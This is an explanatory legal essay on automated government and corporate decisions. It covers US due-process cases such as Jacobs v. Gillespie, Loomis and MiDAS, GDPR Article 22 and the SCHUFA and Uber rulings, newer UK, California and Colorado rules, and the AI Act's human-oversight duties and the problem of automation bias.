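The Supreme Court rejected George Eldridge's claim that he was entitled to a hearing before his disability payments stopped. Eligibility for those payments does not depend on financial need, and the decision is usually based on doctors' reports, which a claimant can answer in writing. The agency also had to give claimants its reasons and full access to its evidence before it stopped paying. The ruling often helps governments that want to avoid hearings, but the Court assumed a degree of openness that many automated systems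 lack.

Ethel Jacobs's case shows how the test applies to an algorithm. Jacobs was 90, had advanced dementia and used a feeding tube. In 2016 Arkansas cut her home care from 46 to 35 hours a week, according to *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016) by Legal Aid of Arkansas, whose lawyers represented her. Aides fed and washed her while her son worked, and later repayment could not make up for missed care, so her private interest was close to that of the welfare recipients in New York.

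The risk of error depends partly on what the state tells the family. If a letter gives only the new number of hours, Jacobs's son cannot know whether a nurse recorded a wrong answer, the program misread a correct one, or the state now thinks people in her condition need less help. Each possibility calls for a different reply, so stating the reasons is valuable, and it costs the state little if the computer has stored the answers and the category it assigned. The test is much less favourable to her claim for an expert examination of the software, which costs far more.

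### Citron's "technological due process"

In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the law professor Danielle Citron argued that courts applying the *Mathews* test would compare the whole cost of examining a program with the benefit to one person, even though a correction helps everyone the program will assess.

Suppose an expert charges $50,000 and has a one-in-five chance of finding a fault that explains the cut. If Jacobs's 11 lost hours are worth $20 each, she loses $11,440 a year, and the expected benefit of the examination to her is $2,288. A court that considered her alone would refuse. In general, an examination that costs *F*, has a probability *q* of finding the fault, and could spare *N* people a loss of *L* each is worthwhile if

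*qNL* > *F*.

Here it pays for itself within a year once the fault affects 22 people.

Citron's argument depends on an agency correcting the program for everyone after it loses one case. Australia's welfare department did not do this when it lost Robodebt cases at the tribunal, so the argument works best when a court can order a correction for a whole group.

Citron also brought automation bias into legal argument. The law disqualifies a hearing officer who has a personal or financial interest in a case, but not one who assumes that computers are right. A claimant may therefore get a hearing that formally satisfies *Goldberg* from an officer who will not seriously consider whether the program made a mistake.

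Her other main complaint was that programmers make rules without meaning to. American agencies must usually publish a proposed rule and take comments before adopting it, but the public gets no such chance to comment on code. Colorado's benefits system asked food stamp applicants whether they were beggars. It also broke federal and state law by applying income and asset limits to breast cancer patients on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes.

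She proposed several remedies:

- Systems should keep an audit trail, a record of the facts and rules behind each step, so that agencies can give proper reasons.
- Agencies should warn hearing officers that software fails, and officers should state which computer-generated findings they relied on.
- Vendors should publish their source code, with exceptions for systems such as the list of people barred from flying.
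- Independent experts should write test cases with known answers, and agencies should run them before launch and after every change of policy.
- The public should have a say in the design, and agencies should consider not automating policies that never went through public rule-making.

Testing looks the most dependable of these. One test case with seasonal earnings would have exposed the error in Robodebt, though officials had other warnings and ignored them. The evidence for making officers explain themselves is weaker. Citron cites research in which operators who had to explain their reliance on automation showed less bias. But in an experiment by Mosier and colleagues, holding pilots accountable had no significant effect. A written explanation would still give an appeal court something to check.

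The Supreme Court has required only compensation afterwards for accidents such as a guard losing a prisoner's mail. A state might argue that a programming mistake is the same kind of accident, but Citron replies that the Court made this exception for errors nobody could predict in time to offer a hearing. Agencies know that software contains mistakes, so they can plan for them.

### Care hours in Arkansas

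Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas used their judgment to decide how many hours of home care disabled and elderly people received. Under the new system, a nurse asked 286 questions, a computer program sorted each person into a level of need, and each level came with a set number of hours, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. Legal Aid of Arkansas reports that 47 percent of participants lost hours.

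After a three-day trial in *Jacobs v. Gillespie*, Judge Marshall (2016) ruled for Jacobs on her complaint that the state had not properly explained the cut to her hours, but against her on the complaint that the state lacked ascertainable standards, meaning rules definite enough for people to know how it decides. The state had to restore her hours until it explained in plain terms why it was reducing them, referring specifically to its method and her health.

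During the trial, the algorithm's inventor, Brant Fries, found that the state's software had put Jacobs in too mild a category. The judgment did not require the state to stop using the program, but the litigation exposed other faults. The Markup (2020) reports that the vendor had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, an error that reduced the hours of hundreds of people. Families might have found such errors sooner if the letters they received had listed the conditions the program counted.

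Seven other people sued in state court over how Arkansas had adopted the algorithm. They said it had cut their hours by an average of 43 percent, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. That 2017 ruling upheld a temporary order protecting them. In May 2018 the trial court barred the state from using the algorithm to set anyone's hours until it had adopted the rule properly. The court found that the public notice of the rule had not described the nature and significance of the change, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services website. This is Citron's complaint about hidden rule-making, although the court based its decision on rule-making procedure and not on the Constitution's guarantee of due process.

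The victory did not restore the nurses' discretion. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that the federal Medicaid agency told the state it would not approve a "subjective methodology such as professional discretion". The state issued an emergency rule, and by the time the Arkansas Supreme Court overturned a contempt order against the department in 2019, the state had introduced another algorithm.

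### Idaho's budgets and Houston's teachers

In Idaho, people with developmental disabilities challenged the formula whose developers had discarded two-thirds of their records. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), a federal appeals court upheld a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before a final decision, because the state's notices "did not specify why individual budgets had decreased" (Smith, 2022, in *Elder v. Gillespie*). In 2016 the trial judge held that the formula itself was too unreliable to satisfy due process. The parties then settled, and the state agreed to develop a replacement.

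The 2016 ruling is unusual because the court considered the quality of the formula as well as the letters, since a number can be arbitrary even if the state explains it clearly. But the defects in Idaho were so basic that the case gives little guidance on a system that is merely less accurate than it could be.

Houston's school district used scores from EVAAS, a product of the software company SAS, to decide which teachers to dismiss. EVAAS estimated how much each teacher had added to pupils' test results. SAS kept the method secret, and neither the teachers nor the district could check a score. The district told teachers that correcting one score would mean rerunning the whole analysis, which could change everyone else's scores.

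In 2017 a federal court in Texas rejected the teachers' argument that the scores were too inaccurate to be a rational basis for dismissal, but let their procedural claim go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check the scores for mistakes. According to the Overlap Podcast's *Digital Qualified Immunity* (2026), the district settled before trial for $237,000 and stopped dismissing teachers on the basis of the scores. No court finally decided whether the district had violated the teachers' rights.

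### Michigan's fraud findings

Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's MiDAS program determined that thousands of people had lied to get unemployment benefits. Claimants alleged that it sent questionnaires to online accounts they no longer used and treated silence as an admission. They also alleged that it spread earnings evenly over a quarter, much as Robodebt did over a whole year. According to the Overlap Podcast, the state's own review found that 93 percent of the fraud findings it examined were wrong.

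The claimants sued officials and software companies in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*. In 2019 a federal appeals court allowed the due process claim against the officials to proceed because the right to notice and a hearing before losing benefits was long established, whatever technology the state used. The court assumed the allegations were true and did not decide whether anyone was liable.

In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, a separate case against the state, the Michigan Supreme Court held in 2022 that people could seek money from the state for violations of the due process guarantee in Michigan's constitution. The state settled for $20 million. The ruling is precedent for allowing such claims, but the settlement sets no rule about how much human review a fraud finding needs.

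### A secret score in a criminal sentence

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two lesser charges in a Wisconsin drive-by shooting case. The judge received a report with COMPAS scores that rated him a high risk. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores because the company that made COMPAS treated its formula as a trade secret.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a sentence imposed by a judge who had considered the defendant's risk scores. The court reasoned that Loomis could check his questionnaire answers and the public records used to calculate the scores, and it held that judges could consider such scores as long as they did not determine the sentence. It also required written warnings for judges, including that the formula was secret and that studies had questioned how it classified minority offenders.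 The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, which left the Wisconsin ruling in place without endorsing it.

This is the only one of these cases in which a court gave much attention to how a human used the output. The sentencing judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. He may well have been right, but there is reason for caution, since pilots in experiments remembered confirming cues that had never appeared. Warnings also give defendants little protection, because a judge may read one and still give the score too much weight without noticing.

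Checking the inputs would not have exposed the faults in Arkansas's program either. A patient could have confirmed that the nurse recorded their diabetes correctly, but the program would still have failed to account for it.

### Trade secrets

American courts have treated secrecy differently. An Idaho court ordered the state to disclose its formula. The Houston court would have let SAS keep its secret, but suggested that a public body might then have to stop using the scores for dismissals. The Wisconsin court accepted secrecy because a judge formally made the decision.

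The Houston approach seems fairest to both sides. A company has no right to make a government use its product, and a government considering a secret formula can choose a different vendor. If a court needs to examine the software, it can limit access to the lawyers and experts in the case. That protects the company, but other people assessed by the same program may learn nothing from the examination.

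Publication alone would not solve the problem for newer systems. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues in *Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026) that systems behind important government decisions must be interpretable, explainable and auditable, and that many popular kinds of AI are not. If the state published the weights of a large model, Jacobs's son still could not tell from them why his mother lost 11 hours. He could learn more by changing one answer at a time and seeing how the hours changed, and the state could allow this without revealing the formula.

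### Immunity

Someone whose due process rights were violated also needs a defendant they can sue. Sovereign immunity generally prevents people from suing a state in federal court without its consent. They can sue state officials for an order to stop a continuing violation, but usually cannot get compensation from the state that way. Qualified immunity protects officials from personally paying damages unless they violated a right that was already clearly established.

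Smith considered both kinds in a dispute over the algorithm that Arkansas introduced in 2019. Three people lost some or all of their home care for two to three months, although each had appealed and asked to keep it until the hearing. The state called this a mistake. The claimants alleged that the state's computers cut services by the tenth day after a notice even if the person had appealed, which would deny people their right to keep benefits during an appeal. The appeals court refused to dismiss the case because the state reassessed people every year using the same system, so the harm could recur, and because the right to adequate notice was clearly established. The officials could still raise qualified immunity later, once there was evidence about what each had done.

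The same appeals court ruled the other way in August 2025, in the case of Gillian Filyaw, a Nebraska woman who had lost her Medicaid coverage. She argued that her notice did not satisfy due process. According to ElderLawAnswers' *State Medicaid Officials Immune from Federal Claim*, the court held that she had not alleged a continuing violation, so sovereign immunity barred her claim. SCOTUSblog's *Filyaw v. Corsi* reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal on 20 January 2026.

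The *Filyaw* ruling matters for automated benefit cuts in the seven states this court covers, although it is not about algorithms. A person who loses benefits once, through a letter that explains nothing, may find it hard to sue state officials in federal court, while someone who faces the same assessment every year has a better chance. The distinction is odd because the person who has lost all their benefits may need the explanation more.

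Qualified immunity also affects which arguments lawyers make. The right to notice dates to *Goldberg*, so officials can hardly claim not to know of it. No comparable line of rulings establishes a right to a reviewer free of automation bias, so an official sued for damages on that ground would have a good chance of immunity.

### How far the cases reach

| Case | Kind of ruling | Main ground | Did the court examine human deference? |
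|---|---|---|---|
| *Jacobs* (Arkansas) | Judgment after trial | The notice lacked reasons | No |
| *Ledgerwood* (Arkansas) | Final order in 2018 | The state adopted the rule improperly | No |
| *K.W.* (Idaho) | Temporary order, then a ruling on the merits and a settlement | Notices lacked reasons, and the formula was unreliable | No |
| Houston teachers | Claim allowed to go to trial, then a settlement | Teachers could not check their scores | No |
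| *Cahoo* (Michigan) | Claim allowed to proceed | People had no proper notice or hearing | No |
| *Bauserman* (Michigan) | Ruling that damages were available, then a settlement | People lost money without due process | No |
| *Loomis* (Wisconsin) | Final judgment against the defendant | The score did not determine the sentence | Partly |

Courts have mostly taken up the demand that people be given reasons and a way to contest decisions, which fits easily into *Goldberg* and does not require a judge to understand the software. Venkatasubban (2026), in *Appeals court upholds ruling that Florida's Medicaid termination notices were unconstitutional*, reports another example from November 2026. Federal appeals judges found that families could not tell from Florida's letters which relatives were losing coverage or why. The state must make both clear before it ends anyone's coverage. The same principle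 would apply whether a person or a program wrote the letters.

Courts have paid less attention to accuracy, except where a system was as poor as Idaho's, and hardly any to automation bias. They have also not taken up a broader criticism that Citron and Ryan Calo made in *The Automated Administrative State* (2020). Legislatures give agencies power because agencies are supposed to have expertise and respond quickly to new problems. An agency that hands its decisions to software it does not understand gives up those advantages, and Citron and Calo argue that this weakens the case for giving it the power at all.

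The gap on automation bias matters because a state can comply with these rulings and still keep a reviewer who approves everything. Suppose Arkansas sends Jacobs a clear letter listing her conditions, her category and the rule that reduced her hours. Her son appeals, and the hearing officer listens to him but upholds the program's decision, as the officer has in every other case. The state has probably satisfied the notice rulings. To show that the officer was not impartial, her son would need to know how often the officer departs from the program's decisions and how long each review takes, but the agency holds those records.

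## When does the law treat a decision as made by the machine alone?

Unlike the American rulings on notice, European data protection law restricts certain decisions because no person took a real part in them. It applies to companies as well as governments. A decision can break this rule even if it was correct and fully explained.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists three conditions for Article 22 to apply: there must be a decision about a person, it must be "based solely on automated processing", and it must have legal effects for the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. Cancelling a contract or refusing a benefit has legal effects. As examples of similarly significant effects, the regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. Choosing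 which advertisement to show someone usually has neither kind of effect.

An organisation may still fully automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

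The idea is older than the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018. France's data protection law of 6 January 1978 restricted the use of automated processing in court decisions that assess a person's behaviour, two years after Joseph Weizenbaum argued against giving computers the work of judges. A European directive extended the principle to other decisions in 1995.

Lawyers long disagreed about whether Article 22 prohibits these decisions or only gives people a right to object to them. If it only gave a right to object, a driver whose account was suspended by software would first have to find out that no person was involved, and the company could keep making such decisions until somebody complained. European data protection authorities read Article 22 as a prohibition in their 2017 guidelines, and the EU's Court of Justice has since done the same.

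### A signature that takes ten seconds

The word "solely" in Article 22 gives organisations a reason to add a human reviewer who does very little. Suppose a delivery platform's software recommends 10,000 suspensions a month. Reviewing each one for ten seconds would take about 28 hours, less than one person's working week, while ten minutes each would take about 1,670 hours, or ten full-time staff. Few companies would pay for the longer review if the shorter one were enough to avoid Article 22.

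Under the 2017 guidelines, human involvement must be meaningful, "not a token review", so a reviewer who approves every score does not take the decision outside Article 22. The reviewer must also have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. California's privacy rules contain a similar test, and the European Data Protection Supervisor's idea of "quasi-automation" addresses the same problem.

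None of these tests sets a minimum time per case or a minimum rate of disagreement. A minimum rate would be a mistake, because a reviewer of a very accurate system should rarely disagree with it. Better evidence would be what the reviewer could see, how long the file stayed open and what happened in cases where the file contradicted the output. (Whether reviewers who pass such a test actually catch errors is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

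The tests work best for identifying reviewers who barely look at a file. They help less with the loan officer who read the courier's file, thought she would repay and followed the software anyway. He had the authority, competence and information to decide differently, so on a natural reading of the guidelines he was meaningfully involved and Article 22 would not apply. The courier would then be unable to demand human intervention under Article 22, a right she would have had if the software alone had refused her.

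### When a score is the decision

The Court of Justice partly closed this gap in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked the bureau to explain the score. SCHUFA argued that it supplied a score and the bank made the decision. On 7 December 2023 the court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

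The court worried that otherwise nobody would have to give a useful explanation. The bank had made the decision without knowing how the score worked, and the bureau, which did know, could say that it had decided nothing. Philosophers would call this an accountability gap, and the ruling addresses it by placing the duty to explain on the organisation that has the information.

Oddly, the credit bureau's legal position depends on how lenders use its scores, which it may not know. Suppose it gives two lenders the same score for the same person. The first lender refuses everyone with that score. Staff at the second compare the score with bank statements and lend to a third of such applicants. The score counts as a decision in the first case and probably not in the second.

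The ruling may still help the courier, because the officer who set aside his own judgment surely drew strongly on the score. But SCHUFA and the bank were separate organisations, and it is less clear that the reasoning applies when a lender runs its own software and its own employee signs the decision.

A second ruling, on 27 February 2025, concerned what an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision. According to Rijo, the court held that the organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, and that handing over a formula is not enough. The organisation can, for example, tell the person how different data would have changed the result,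 which is the kind of information Ethel Jacobs's son needed in Arkansas.

To keep its method secret, Dun & Bradstreet had to put its trade secret claim before the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh it against the customer's right to an explanation. This seems fairer than the outcome of the Loomis case in Wisconsin, where the formula stayed secret. In May 2025 an Austrian court applied the Dun & Bradstreet ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information.

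Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a decision was not made solely by a machine. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk AI systems, including many used for recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the organisation (the "deployer") to explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

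The courier could use Article 86 even though a loan officer signed the refusal. The article would not entitle her to a new decision, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. The act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the article's starting date, but the EU has been revising the timetable for high-risk systems, which affects who can rely on the article in practice.

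### The Uber fine

The largest penalty so far for breaking Article 22 arose from a complaint on behalf of 171 Uber drivers in France. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, filed the complaint with France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, in 2020 and added to it in 2021. The Dutch data protection authority led the investigation because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam. According to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the same complaint had already led to a €10 million fine in 2023 for failing to inform drivers and a €290 million fine in 2024 for transferring data outside the EU.

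The new case concerned events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems checked for signs of fraud, such as unnecessary detours that raised the fare or trips that drivers accepted but did not intend to complete. The systems temporarily deactivated the accounts of drivers they flagged for suspected fraud. They did the same when customer ratings fell too low, and the Dutch authority found that persistently low ratings led to permanent deactivation. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were deactivated.

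A person should check such cases because a driver who takes a longer route to avoid an accident may look the same in location data as one who is cheating the passenger. A person could ask the driver or look at that day's traffic reports, but software that closes the account by itself does neither.

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises the authority's findings that Uber had broken the prohibition on fully automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about them. Uber has since stopped both violations. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said a human should have looked at the decisions first.

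Uber disputes part of this account. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivation (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). But Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*, reports Uber as saying that it *no longer* deactivates accounts permanently by automated means alone. That wording would not rule out that it did so before, so the difference could matter on appeal.

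Even if a court accepts that people made all the permanent decisions, it would still have to consider the temporary suspensions. Uber could argue that a brief suspension does not affect a driver significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. The length of the suspension would probably matter, since this argument is plausible for twenty minutes but hardly for two weeks. A driver who lives on daily earnings may feel even a weekend's loss.

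Uber also calls the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The fine comes to about €6.5 million for each of those drivers, but the count covers only one year and one reason for deactivation, and it leaves out everyone whom the software suspended on suspicion of fraud. Rijo (2026) notes in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* that the authority has not published its own count of affected drivers or said how much of the fine relates to each violation.

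The authority based the fine on Uber's size. The GDPR caps such fines at 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, which for Uber was about €44.5 billion in 2025, so the maximum was about €1.78 billion. The fine is roughly 46 percent of that. This method makes sense for deterring a large company, but it doesn't measure what drivers lost, and none of the money goes to them. A Swiss digital rights group is preparing a separate claim for compensation.

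Uber has appealed, and no court had made a final decision by early October 2026, when the European Data Protection Board published its summary. European courts may well reduce or overturn the fine, as they have with other large penalties after years of appeals.

The case also leaves the question of token review largely unresolved. The CNIL describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in the decisions, so the Dutch authority did not have to say how much involvement would have been enough. A company that responded to the decision by hiring a reviewer to approve a suspension every ten seconds could still argue that its suspensions were not fully automated.

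### A proposed change in the EU and a new default in Britain

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. The new text would replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of situations in which organisations may make them. It would also let an organisation rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. The second change matters more, because a lender can nearly always find somebody to read a loan application, so a strict reading of "necessary" would rule out many automated refusals.

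*Assessment of the first draft* (2026), from the digital rights network EDRi, reports that national governments appeared to have removed the change to Article 22 from an early compromise text. The governments agreed their final negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), and must next negotiate with the European Parliament and the Commission. The final package may differ from the early draft, and the Commission's version of the change could return in those talks. The existing Article 22 remains the law until the EU adopts an amendment.

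In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. Organisations may now make significant decisions by automated means for any otherwise lawful purpose, as long as they tell the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data.

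The British law defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", so the test for whether human review is merely token is now in the legislation. Organisations applying this test must consider how far the decision depends on profiling. Ministers can also specify by regulation that particular arrangements do or do not count as meaningful human involvement.

Under the British rules, a platform could probably suspend a driver automatically and offer a human review afterwards. This costs much less than reviewing every case and avoids the errors reviewers make when they overturn correct outputs. But it helps only drivers who complain, and Huq's doubts about who appeals apply here too.

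### California and Colorado

California's privacy regulator has finished its regulations on automated decision-making technology, and businesses must comply with the duties in them from 1 January 2027. The regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Businesses that use it for significant decisions must give notice and, in some cases, let people opt out. The regulations apply only to businesses that California's privacy law covers (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). They therefore don't apply to a public welfare agency, even if its staff have little part in its decisions.

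California's second law, SB 947, covers discipline and dismissal by public and private employers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the statute. An employer may not rely "solely" on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it relies "primarily" on one, a person must corroborate the decision, and the employer must tell the employee that this happened. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for that decision.

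"Primarily" is an improvement on "solely" because an employer can no longer avoid the rule just by adding a reviewer. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) says that a manager will need to review evaluations, personnel files, work product, peer reviews and witness interviews, but the duty to corroborate is weaker than that. The statute lists those sources only as examples, and it also lets the reviewer use the data that produced the output. If software recommends dismissing a cleaner because of low customer ratings, a manager could look at the same ratings and call the recommendation corroborated. A reviewer whose job is to find support for a recommendation may also be less likely to look for evidence against it.

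SB 947 deals better with the problem of proof that Jacobs's son would have faced in Arkansas. In an enforcement case, once someone shows that an employer used an automated system for such a decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

The law is narrower than its early drafts. Those drafts protected "workers" and mentioned "deactivation", as the versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show, but the main duties in the final text protect "employees" against discipline and termination. The law therefore probably doesn't cover drivers who count as independent contractors, as most Uber drivers in California do. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, so 126 dismissals with one violation each would lead to $63,000 in penalties. Courts can also grant other relief.

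SB 947 does not cover hiring either. SB 7, an earlier California bill, did cover hiring, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending Labor Code to regulate automated decision systems in employment*, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2025.

Colorado's law has a lower threshold than either of California's. It applies when an output "materially influences" an important decision, for instance by ranking, scoring or recommending people, even if a person makes the final choice. *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes the law's duties. Deployers must tell people before using the technology. Within 30 days of a decision against someone, they must explain it in plain language, describe the technology's role and say how to request meaningful human review. People can also correct wrong data, but they cannot sue under the law because only the state attorney general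 enforces it.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the attorney general was still writing the detailed rules in the autumn of 2026. A draft from August offered a low and a high threshold for when an output is more than a trivial factor. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a letter from the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects that the revised draft of 6 October presumes material influence too readily. He also asks for at least twelve months to comply, since the attorney general had promised only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first.

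Enforcement of Colorado's new AI law was probably not suspended. One news report, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026), states that enforcement is suspended because of a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against the state's earlier AI law. But the Chamber's letter later that month asked for a grace period, which would hardly have been necessary if enforcement of the new law had been on hold. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January as the deadline.

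### One job applicant under six rules

Suppose a parcel company is hiring warehouse supervisors in Berlin, Manchester, Los Angeles and Denver, and buys software that scores each application from 0 to 100. In each city, one applicant scores 58 because the software treats a year spent caring for a parent as unexplained unemployment. The company could use the scores in three ways. The software could automatically reject everyone below 60. A recruiter could look at a list of names and scores below 60 and click "reject all". Or a trained recruiter could read each application beside its score, with the power to interview anyone.

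| Rule | Automatic rejection | "Reject all" | Recruiter reads each file |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (Berlin) | Covered | Probably covered | Probably not, unless the recruiter draws strongly on the score |
| AI Act, Article 86 (Berlin) | Covered, once in effect for the system | Covered, once in effect for the system | Covered if the decision rests on the score |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D (Manchester) | Covered | Probably covered | Probably not |
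| California privacy rules (Los Angeles) | Covered | Probably covered | Not covered |
| California SB 947 (Los Angeles) | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (Denver) | Covered | Covered | Covered if the score is more than a trivial factor |

The consequences of being covered also differ by jurisdiction. In Berlin, the company may not reject applicants automatically unless one of the three exceptions applies. It might argue that automation is necessary for entering into an employment contract, but that argument looks weak because a recruiter could read 500 applications in about 42 hours, at five minutes each. The Commission's proposed change would make the argument much stronger. In Manchester, the company can reject applicants automatically and offer a human review afterwards. In Denver, it can also reject them automatically if it gives notice, explains the rejection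 and reviews it on request.

The third column matters most for over-reliance. The recruiter might read about the sick parent, think the applicant would do well and still reject her because of her score of 58. In Manchester and Los Angeles, these rules probably wouldn't protect her, because a competent person read the file. In Denver she could still ask for an explanation and a second look, because Colorado's test depends on the score's influence, not on whether the recruiter took part. The drawback is that the company owes the same notices to applicants whose recruiter weighed the score carefully and was right to reject them.

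## Can required human oversight prevent over-reliance?

Article 22 of the GDPR probably does not protect the applicant whom the recruiter liked but rejected because of a score of 58. The EU's AI Act instead regulates the conditions under which people like this recruiter work.

### What Articles 14 and 26 require

Both articles apply only to the Act's "high-risk" AI systems, such as the parcel company's hiring software. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training, and authority, as well as the necessary support". In the recruiter's case, the software company would be responsible for the screen and the instructions, and the parcel company for choosing and training the recruiter.

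Article 14 also requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier know of no other EU law that names a cognitive bias, and they found little in the legislative history to explain why lawmakers chose this one. The Act doesn't mention algorithm aversion, although a recruiter who rejects a system's good advice also harms applicants. Lawmakers may have been less worried about human mistakes than about a shift of power to machines.

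The Act therefore addresses the psychologists' critique more directly than any of the court rulings on due process. But it places the explicit duty on the provider, although the deployer controls the workload, training and working environment. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the deployer's duty to train and support its staff should also cover automation bias. That seems right, because otherwise the provider could put a warning in the manual while the parcel company allowed its staff ten seconds per application.

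Article 6(3) creates a second gap by letting a provider decide for itself, before selling a system, that the system poses no significant risk and is therefore exempt. One permitted ground is that the system is not meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment without proper human review. Because of automation bias, it may influence the decision anyway. Article 14 does not apply to exempt systems, so a provider that assumes proper review will happen can avoid the duty meant to make that review effective.

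### When the duties apply

Neither duty applies yet. The AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most duties on high-risk systems, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, entered into force six days earlier and postponed it. For stand-alone systems, which include hiring and credit software, the new date is 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028, the law firm VdA reports.

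Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers wanted companies to have technical standards and guidelines before the duties began. Laux and Ruschemeier want those standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, so that a company could not rely on a remedy that experiments had discredited. They also argue that a company can comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still break Article 22 of the GDPR if the score is the decisive factor in its staff's decisions.

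### Proving that a reviewer was biased

Suppose a regulator investigates the parcel company in 2028. Because awareness of automation bias is a state of mind, the provider could argue that it only had to make that awareness possible, which a printed warning does. Laux and Ruschemeier reject this reading because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. They think evidence that automation bias occurred could help show that a company failed in its duty, which can lead to a substantial fine.

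However, one bad decision is weak evidence of automation bias. A recruiter who normally catches 70 percent of the software's errors still misses 30 percent. The chance of missing five in a row is 0.3⁵, or about 1 in 400, if the errors are equally hard to spot and each review is independent. Five straight misses would be suspicious, but they might show only that the recruiter reviews applications badly. To attribute them to automation bias, the regulator would also need to know how the recruiter judges similar applications without a score, and the company may never have recorded that.

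Laux and Ruschemeier think recreating the decision process in an experiment would usually cost too much and take too long. They expect regulators to rely instead on psychologists who examine the instructions, the working conditions and the time stamps on decisions. They do not say how much of this evidence would be enough to show over-reliance. A log showing that a reviewer spent ten seconds on a thirty-page file would be persuasive, but it would be hard to conclude much from one showing ten minutes.

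The regulator also has to know which decisions were wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a provider that treats hiring software as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80 percent of the highest group's rate. Software that selects four of ten men and three of ten women fails this test, because the women's rate is 75 percent of the men's. But selecting one more woman would make the rates equal, and a recruiter could reasonably think the original list fair. EU discrimination law also does not treat the 80 percent threshold as decisive. It would therefore be hard to say whether a recruiter who accepted the list had over-relied on the software.

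A duty to limit caseloads or to test reviewers would be much easier to enforce than a duty about awareness, because a regulator can check both from records.

### Green's case against oversight policies

Even a well-enforced duty of human oversight helps only if people can carry it out. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by software, fourteen stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that most of the evidence shows people cannot reliably provide any of these forms of oversight.

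The policies that call for meaningful input broadly expect reviewers to understand how the software works, have the authority to override it and weigh all the relevant information. American judges already have the authority to override risk tools, and Green cites evidence that they often use it to detain people whom a tool would release. They are also often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were.

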